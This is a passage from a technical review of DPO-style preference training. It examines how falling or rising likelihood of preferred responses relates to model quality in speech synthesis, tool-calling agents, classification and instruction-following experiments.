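APO-zero was also much less sensitive to β. When Vu and colleagues lowered β to 0.01 in CosyVoice with recordings, DPO's error rates rose to 29.78% and 63.02% on the two test sets, while APO-zero's stayed at 3.77% on both. A developer who can't try many values of β might prefer APO-zero for that reason alone.

Another experiment kept the loss function and changed the data. In its first phase, each preferred response began with the expert's speech tokens and ended with the model's own continuation. The second phase used complete expert responses and new dispreferred ones. For DPO with Qwen3-TTS speech on CosyVoice, this schedule reduced the fall in likelihood from 0.318 to 0.164 per token, but error rates rose from 3.27% to 4.27% on LibriTTS and from 2.60% to 3.48% on SEED.

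### The preferred reward as a warning sign

Likelihood could still be useful for monitoring training, even if controlling it doesn't guarantee a better model. Tang (2026) tested this in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, using Qwen3.5-9B as a customer-service agent that looks up records and makes changes through software tools. Tang found where successful and failed attempts at the same task diverged, then used the next action in the successful attempt as the preferred response and the next action in the failed attempt as the dispreferred response. This gave 161 pairs.

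Tang trained 16 configurations of ordinary DPO with different values of β, learning rates and numbers of steps. Three of them show the pattern:

| Steps | Learning rate | Preferred reward | Margin | Pairs ranked correctly | Result on the agent's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | Average score rose from 0.338 to 0.355 |
| 150 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | Banking score collapsed to 0.01 |
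| 150 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | Severe loss of ability on airline and retail tasks |

The worst of these models had the widest margin and ranked the most pairs correctly, so a developer relying on those two measures, as developers usually do, would have chosen it. Across the 16 configurations, Tang found that a positive preferred reward was the most useful sign of a good checkpoint. The best checkpoint's preferred reward was only just above zero, which means the preferred actions had kept their likelihood but gained little.

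Longer training and a higher learning rate could explain both the falling reward and the damage. Tang tested no loss that keeps the reward from falling, so the results don't show that such a loss would have prevented the damage. The improvement in the best model is small, and Tang chose that model from 16 candidates using the same benchmark tasks that supplied the preference pairs. An earlier version was trained without the planning instructions that the agent received in use, and its score fell from 0.349 to 0.296. The drop associated with this mismatch was larger than the whole gain from DPO.

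### What an SFT term leaves unprotected

The preferred reward can stop being a useful warning sign once the loss acts on it directly. In Yuan's financial-filing study, an SFT term kept the preferred reward close to zero, but accuracy at sorting queries into five categories still fell from 93.8% to 63.6%.

Accuracy had already dropped by 8.6 points after 20 of the 180 training steps, although the margin was only 0.75. Average accuracy was lowest, at 58.7%, when the margin was about 3. At that point, 19.6% of the replies didn't begin with a valid label, often because the model had generated a new one from words in the query, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. By the end of training, that share had fallen to 10.6%, but the model gave a valid but incorrect label more often, in 25.8% of cases.

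Yuan also tracked the likelihood of the correct answers to the test questions, which the SFT term didn't cover. Their log-probability fell by an average of 0.15 per token for extracting details from filings, 1.04 for tool calls and 1.47 for category labels. A drop of 1.47 per token makes a four-token label about 360 times less likely.

Even the likelihood of the correct answer doesn't determine accuracy. Tool calls lost over two thirds as much log-probability per token as category labels, but their accuracy fell by only 3.5 points. A model that always picks its most likely next token can still give the right answer if the alternatives become less likely too. On the extraction task, where accuracy hardly changed, Yuan found that the log-probability of two kinds of incorrect answer fell 2 to 3.5 times as much as that of correct answers.

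These results come from one small model trained on synthetic pairs, with only a small fraction of its weights updated. No comparison run tested whether the SFT term reduced the damage or added to it.

### When higher likelihood does harm

Raising the preferred response's likelihood can also make a model worse. Shi, Land and Locatelli (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied DPO, IPO and similar losses. They found that higher likelihood was associated with better memory for factual patterns, but slightly lower likelihood tended to give more varied output and better results in unfamiliar situations. They call raising likelihood too far "likelihood over-optimisation".

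Too much variety can also hurt a model, and Shi and colleagues identify two signs that this has begun. One is a fall in the entropy of the *k* most likely tokens at each step, which measures how evenly probability is spread among them. The other is a fall in their combined probability. Suppose the top three tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and training changes these to 0.6, 0.1 and 0.05. Their combined probability falls from 0.90 to 0.75, which leaves more probability for less likely tokens. If we rescale the three to sum to one, their entropy falls from 1.06 to 0.63, because the first token now dominates. A developer can monitor both signs without knowing how likely the preferred responses are.

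Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, tested the trade-off more directly. They built a variant of DPO called DPO-PG, which adjusts each update so that the preferred response becomes more likely while the dispreferred one becomes less likely or stays level. They designed it to study the effect of this control, not as a method to recommend, so they had little reason to favour it. They trained Mistral-7B on two instruction-following datasets and compared DPO-PG with DPO at four values of β:

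| Training data | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, DPO-PG | WildBench, DPO | WildBench, DPO-PG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie-Pro | 18.5–23.4% | 19.6% | 1141.7–1146.9 | 1130.1 |
| Magpie-G27 | 25.4–30.0% | 24.0% | 1136.9–1148.7 | 1130.1 |

Arena-Hard gives a win rate on open-ended requests. WildBench uses requests from real users and reports Elo ratings, as used in chess. DPO-PG did worse than DPO in every comparison except the one with DPO at β = 0.2 on Arena-Hard after training on Magpie-Pro. The gaps on WildBench were small, at 7 to 19 rating points, which corresponds to DPO winning about 51% to 53% of direct comparisons. The comparison also included four attempts to find a good setting for DPO.

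The result reversed on eight question-answering benchmarks, where DPO-PG did better. Won and colleagues summarise these benchmarks with a rank-based average, which doesn't show how many more questions the model answered correctly. They saw similar trends with Gemma-2-9B.

Their explanation is that good open-ended answers have many qualities, so a model has to spread its probability over a wider range of text. The preferred responses, which often start out fairly likely, lose some probability as a result. On this view, displacement is part of learning to write well, whereas factual questions reward concentrating probability on the right answer.

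To support this, they divide each response's new probability by its reference probability, rescale the ratios to sum to one, and measure the entropy of the result. They expect this entropy to be higher than the reference policy's if training has spread probability out, and lower if training has concentrated it. That rule isn't reliable. Suppose the reference gives three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and training sharpens these to 0.8, 0.16 and 0.04. The entropy of the rescaled ratios is 0.96, higher than the reference's 0.90, even though probability has become more concentrated. An unchanged policy has equal ratios, which give the highest possible entropy. The benchmark results don't depend on this measure, but the explanation for them remains a hypothesis.

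### Which tasks and data benefit

Some of the experiments from earlier sections, mostly by the methods' inventors, help to fill in the picture. The table compares each form of control with DPO on the same data:

| Task | Preferred responses | Control | Result compared with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, 70B model | Correct solutions | SFT term | Helped, by 11 points |
| Speech | Human recordings | APO-zero | Helped, with fewer errors on both models |
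| Factual questions, 7B model | Instruction-following answers | DPO-PG | Helped, by an unknown amount |
| School mathematics, 1.5B model | From the model's own attempts | DPO-Positive or APO | No significant difference |
| Speech, CosyVoice | A stronger synthesiser's output | APO-zero | No real difference |
| Open-ended requests, 7B model | Instruction-following answers | DPO-PG | Mostly harmed, slightly |
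| Summaries and dialogue, 2.8B model | Better of two replies | SFT term | Harmed, by 2 to 4 points |
| Knowledge and reasoning questions, 8B model | Mostly weaker models' answers | APO-zero | Harmed, by 1 to 2 points on average over checkpoints |

Holding up the likelihood of the preferred response seems to help most when that response is good enough to copy and few other answers would be as good. A correct solution meets both conditions, but the better of two ordinary dialogue replies often meets neither. Speech from recordings fits this pattern less well, because APO-zero helped there mainly by avoiding the damage DPO caused.

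The division between factual and open-ended tasks also has exceptions. Cal-DPO raises the likelihood of preferred responses, yet it beat DPO on open-ended dialogue in its inventors' tests. In the four-dataset experiment, APO-zero's best result included a large gain on trivia questions but a loss on academic and professional questions, although both kinds are factual.
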